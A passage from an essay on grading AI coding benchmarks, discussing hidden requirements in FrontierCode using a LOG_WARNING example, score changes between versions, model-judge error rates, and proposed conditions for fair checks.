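### The LOG_WARNING task

Lu and colleagues work through an example from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task is to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the code. The function should add the prefix `warning:` and always print to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

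Some warnings run over several lines. One way to write them, with invented text, is to pass the whole message to the new function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes schema identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Another is to use the function for the first line and then print the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes schema identifiers.\n";
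std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both print exactly the same thing. A blocker requires the first form, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second.

The argument for the blocker is that a later change could split the message. Suppose someone edits `LOG_WARNING()` so that warnings go to a log file. In the first version the whole message moves to the file, but in the second only one line moves and the rest stays on the screen. A programmer could foresee this from the task, which requires the warnings to be encapsulated so that other code doesn't need to know where they go. The task also specifies that the function returns an output stream, which C++ programmers routinely use for several pieces of text in a row.

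However, according to the task, warnings are *always* printed to standard error, so an agent that writes to `std::cerr` is relying on something its instructions present as permanent. The agent is also told to use the new function wherever the code prints `warning:` and a message, and the later lines of a long warning don't have that prefix. Read literally, the instructions allow what Opus 4.8 did.

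A defender can reply that a maintainer would naturally consider a three-line warning to be one message, and that the benchmark exists to test whether models read requests as a maintainer would. That is a good reason to include the criterion in the rubric, but a less convincing reason to make it a blocker. A maintainer who disliked the second version could say so in one sentence, and the contributor could fix it in a minute or two. Yet FrontierCode gives the patch a zero, the same score as a patch that does nothing. The zero is accurate as a judgment of whether the maintainer would merge this exact version, but misleading as a measure of how much work remains.

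Two simple experiments would help settle this. Cognition could give the task to experienced C++ programmers who haven't seen the rubric and count how many choose the first form. It could also show both versions to other maintainers and ask whether they would hold up a merge over the difference. If nearly every programmer wrote the first form, Opus 4.8 would be missing something that people pick up from the same prompt. If half of them wrote the second, the blocker would look more like one author's preference.

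### From FrontierCode 1.0 to 2.0

In the first version, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported the average score at its best level. Opus 4.8 scored highest on the full set of 150 tasks (51.8%), the hardest 100 (34.3%) and the hardest 50 (13.4%). On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37% on the full set but only 3.8% on the hardest 50.

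One model's score therefore ranged from 13% to 52% depending on which tasks were counted, even though the grading stayed the same. The lowest scores need particular care because, if Cognition picked the hardest tasks by how badly models did on them, that set would also pick up tasks with unfair criteria. Similarly, OpenAI found many faulty tests among the problems that o3 often failed.

Version 1.1 kept sets of 100 and 150 tasks but changed the rules on internet use. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may use the internet, but a run scores zero if the grader flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution. The models run in different agent software, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a score partly reflects that software.

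Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, changed the tasks themselves. They come from 55% more projects and now include security fixes and performance work. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. These are the scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Difference in points |
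|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The tasks in 2.0 are larger and the standard is higher, so the lower scores don't mean that the models got worse. More blockers would lower scores even if the models' code were equally good. In the earlier illustration, going from seven blockers to ten would raise the share of good patches that wrongly score zero from 19% to 26%. Opus 5.5's 45.5% is an average score, and its pass rate must be at least that high, because passing patches earn at most full marks and failing ones earn nothing.

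Cognition points out that version 2.0 separates models more clearly. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models grew from about 11 points to 28. This makes the benchmark more useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show that the requirements are fair. A test that required its authors' preferred variable names would also separate models if some were better at guessing them.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning conditions for correctness that an agent should infer from the instructions and the code. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the program when a similar part has the same bug, and the agent should fix both. Most maintainers would probably want that, but the right amount of thoroughness varies. In the OpenRefine task described earlier, the fix had to leave comma-separated files alone. FrontierCode also limits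 scope, so an agent that doesn't see the rubric has to work out whether a second fix would count as thoroughness or as an unrelated edit. The answer is often clear from the code, for instance if both parts feed the same feature. When it isn't, either choice is reasonable and the rubric shouldn't count either as a failure.

The reference solutions also differ from what the projects merged in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in version 1.0. There is good reason for this, since Cognition's audits often found subtle errors in the merged code, and one audit uncovered a security hole that Cognition reported to the maintainers. But a benchmark of mergeable code should also show how often the merged changes would pass. Without a human baseline like METR's, nobody can tell how far the models' scores fall short of what people achieve.

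Outsiders can't work out this baseline because Cognition keeps the tasks private. It does so to keep models from learning the answers, which is a reasonable response to what OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Cognition will run the evaluation on other companies' models, but outside researchers can't inspect the blockers, so a fault like the one in the Pylint test could go unnoticed for a long time.

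Cognition also sells coding agents and ranks its own model, SWE-2, alongside its competitors'. The scores show no obvious favouritism, since SWE-2 came third of the eight on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. It could still have a subtler advantage if the people who train it know what the graders look for. Cognition could answer both concerns by publishing a random sample of the tasks it has stopped using, with their rubrics and some of the patches that failed.

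### Other ways to grade what the task leaves out

One alternative is to state every requirement. Cognition contrasts its own prompts with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists which features to include and which to ignore, gives the exact speed the result must reach, and describes what the hidden tests will compare. A failure can't be blamed on missing instructions, but the task doesn't measure the agent's ability to infer what a user wants.

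Experts wrote the prompts in Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* to be underspecified, so the agent must decide where to look and what to try, but the benchmark asks about matters of fact. It has separate parts for answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring. The first has 124 questions about 11 projects. One asks what happens when a mail server with a low retry limit tries to deliver to a machine that never responds, including how long each attempt takes and what appears in the log. The agent has to run the software to find out.

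The answer to such a question doesn't depend on anyone's taste, because another programmer can run the same server and see the same log. The grader must still judge which facts a complete answer should contain. The strictest measure requires an answer to meet every criterion in the rubric, and the best models did this for about 30% of the questions. The approach is hard to extend to most unwritten standards, because running a program won't show whether a maintainer wants a new feature.

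If a requirement doesn't affect the program's output, grading it means reading the code, and large benchmarks usually use a language model to do this. Yu and colleagues' model judges reached 81% agreement with human experts, but whether that is good enough depends on what the judgement is for.

Suppose 20 of 100 patches break a standard, and a judge classifies about 81% of both good and bad patches correctly. It will catch about 16 of the 20 bad patches but also flag about 15 of the 80 good ones, so nearly half its flags will be wrong. If the criterion counts for a tenth of the score, each false flag lowers a good patch's score by 0.1. If the criterion is a blocker, each false flag reduces the score to zero. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag only about 2% of the good patches. Model judges are therefore much easier to defend for minor criteria than for blockers,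 unless a person checks the patches they fail. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk by preferring tests for anything that tests can settle and using model graders for softer qualities such as readability.

SlopCodeBench instead makes agents extend their own earlier code. Nobody has to define good design beforehand, because an agent that designs badly makes its own later work harder. In the LOG_WARNING dispute, for example, if the next task were to send all warnings to a file, an agent that had passed whole messages to `LOG_WARNING()` could edit one function, while an agent that had mixed in `std::cerr` would also have to find every line that used it. An ordinary test could check whether any warning text still reached the screen.

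Choosing the follow-up tasks brings back some of the original problem, because whoever writes them still decides which kinds of foresight to reward. If no task asks for a change to the logger, the mixed version does no harm. A fair task writer would choose changes that the project's history makes likely. Agents may also cope well with tangled code that a person would struggle to read, in which case their results on the follow-up tasks wouldn't show how hard the code is for people to maintain.

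### Conditions for a fair check

These cases suggest three conditions that a hidden requirement should meet before it counts against a model:

1. A competent newcomer could discover it from the task and the project.
2. Several maintainers would enforce it.
3. The check accepts any solution that meets it, including ones that its author didn't think of.

The first condition is the one that OpenAI's auditors applied, and programmers who are new to the project can test it by attempting the task. If ten of them try and none meets the requirement, probably no more than about a quarter of such programmers would. There is no obvious cut-off for what counts as discoverable, so it would be better to publish the newcomers' success rate next to the models'. A model that meets a requirement 40% of the time looks weak if people meet it 90% of the time, but rather good if they meet it only 30%.

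To meet the second condition, a benchmark could ask three maintainers separately and keep only the requirements that all three would enforce. A rule that half of a project's maintainers would enforce has a 50% chance of being included when one of them writes the rubric, but only a 12.5% chance when three must agree. The drawback is that a rule that nine in ten would enforce is included only 73% of the time. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for blockers, since wrongly including one does more damage than leaving one out. Many projects have only one active maintainer, whose personal standard is the project's standard, so for those projects the benchmark has to rely more on the first condition.

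The third condition needs solutions from people other than the author. SWE-Gate's compliant and non-compliant fixes show that a check can tell two patches apart, but a third patch with an unexpected design might still fail for the wrong reason. Applied to the cases above, the three conditions give mixed results:

| Hidden requirement | Could a newcomer discover it? | Would several maintainers enforce it? | Does the check allow other solutions? |
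|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint: call the helper `get_annotation` | No | Very unlikely | No |
| SymPy: fix two more issues | Not from the description | They merged all three fixes | Probably |
| jsonschema: pass whole warnings to `LOG_WARNING()` | Probably | Unknown | Only if it also accepts the message as a single piece of text |
| Pydantic: keep old schemas working | Doubtful, because the version policy suggests otherwise | One reviewer did | Yes, if it tests old code against the new version |

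A benchmark can still use a requirement that fails only the first condition by letting the agent submit a first version, giving it the reviewer's comment, and grading the revision. The requirement is then stated, as it was for the Pydantic contributor after the review.
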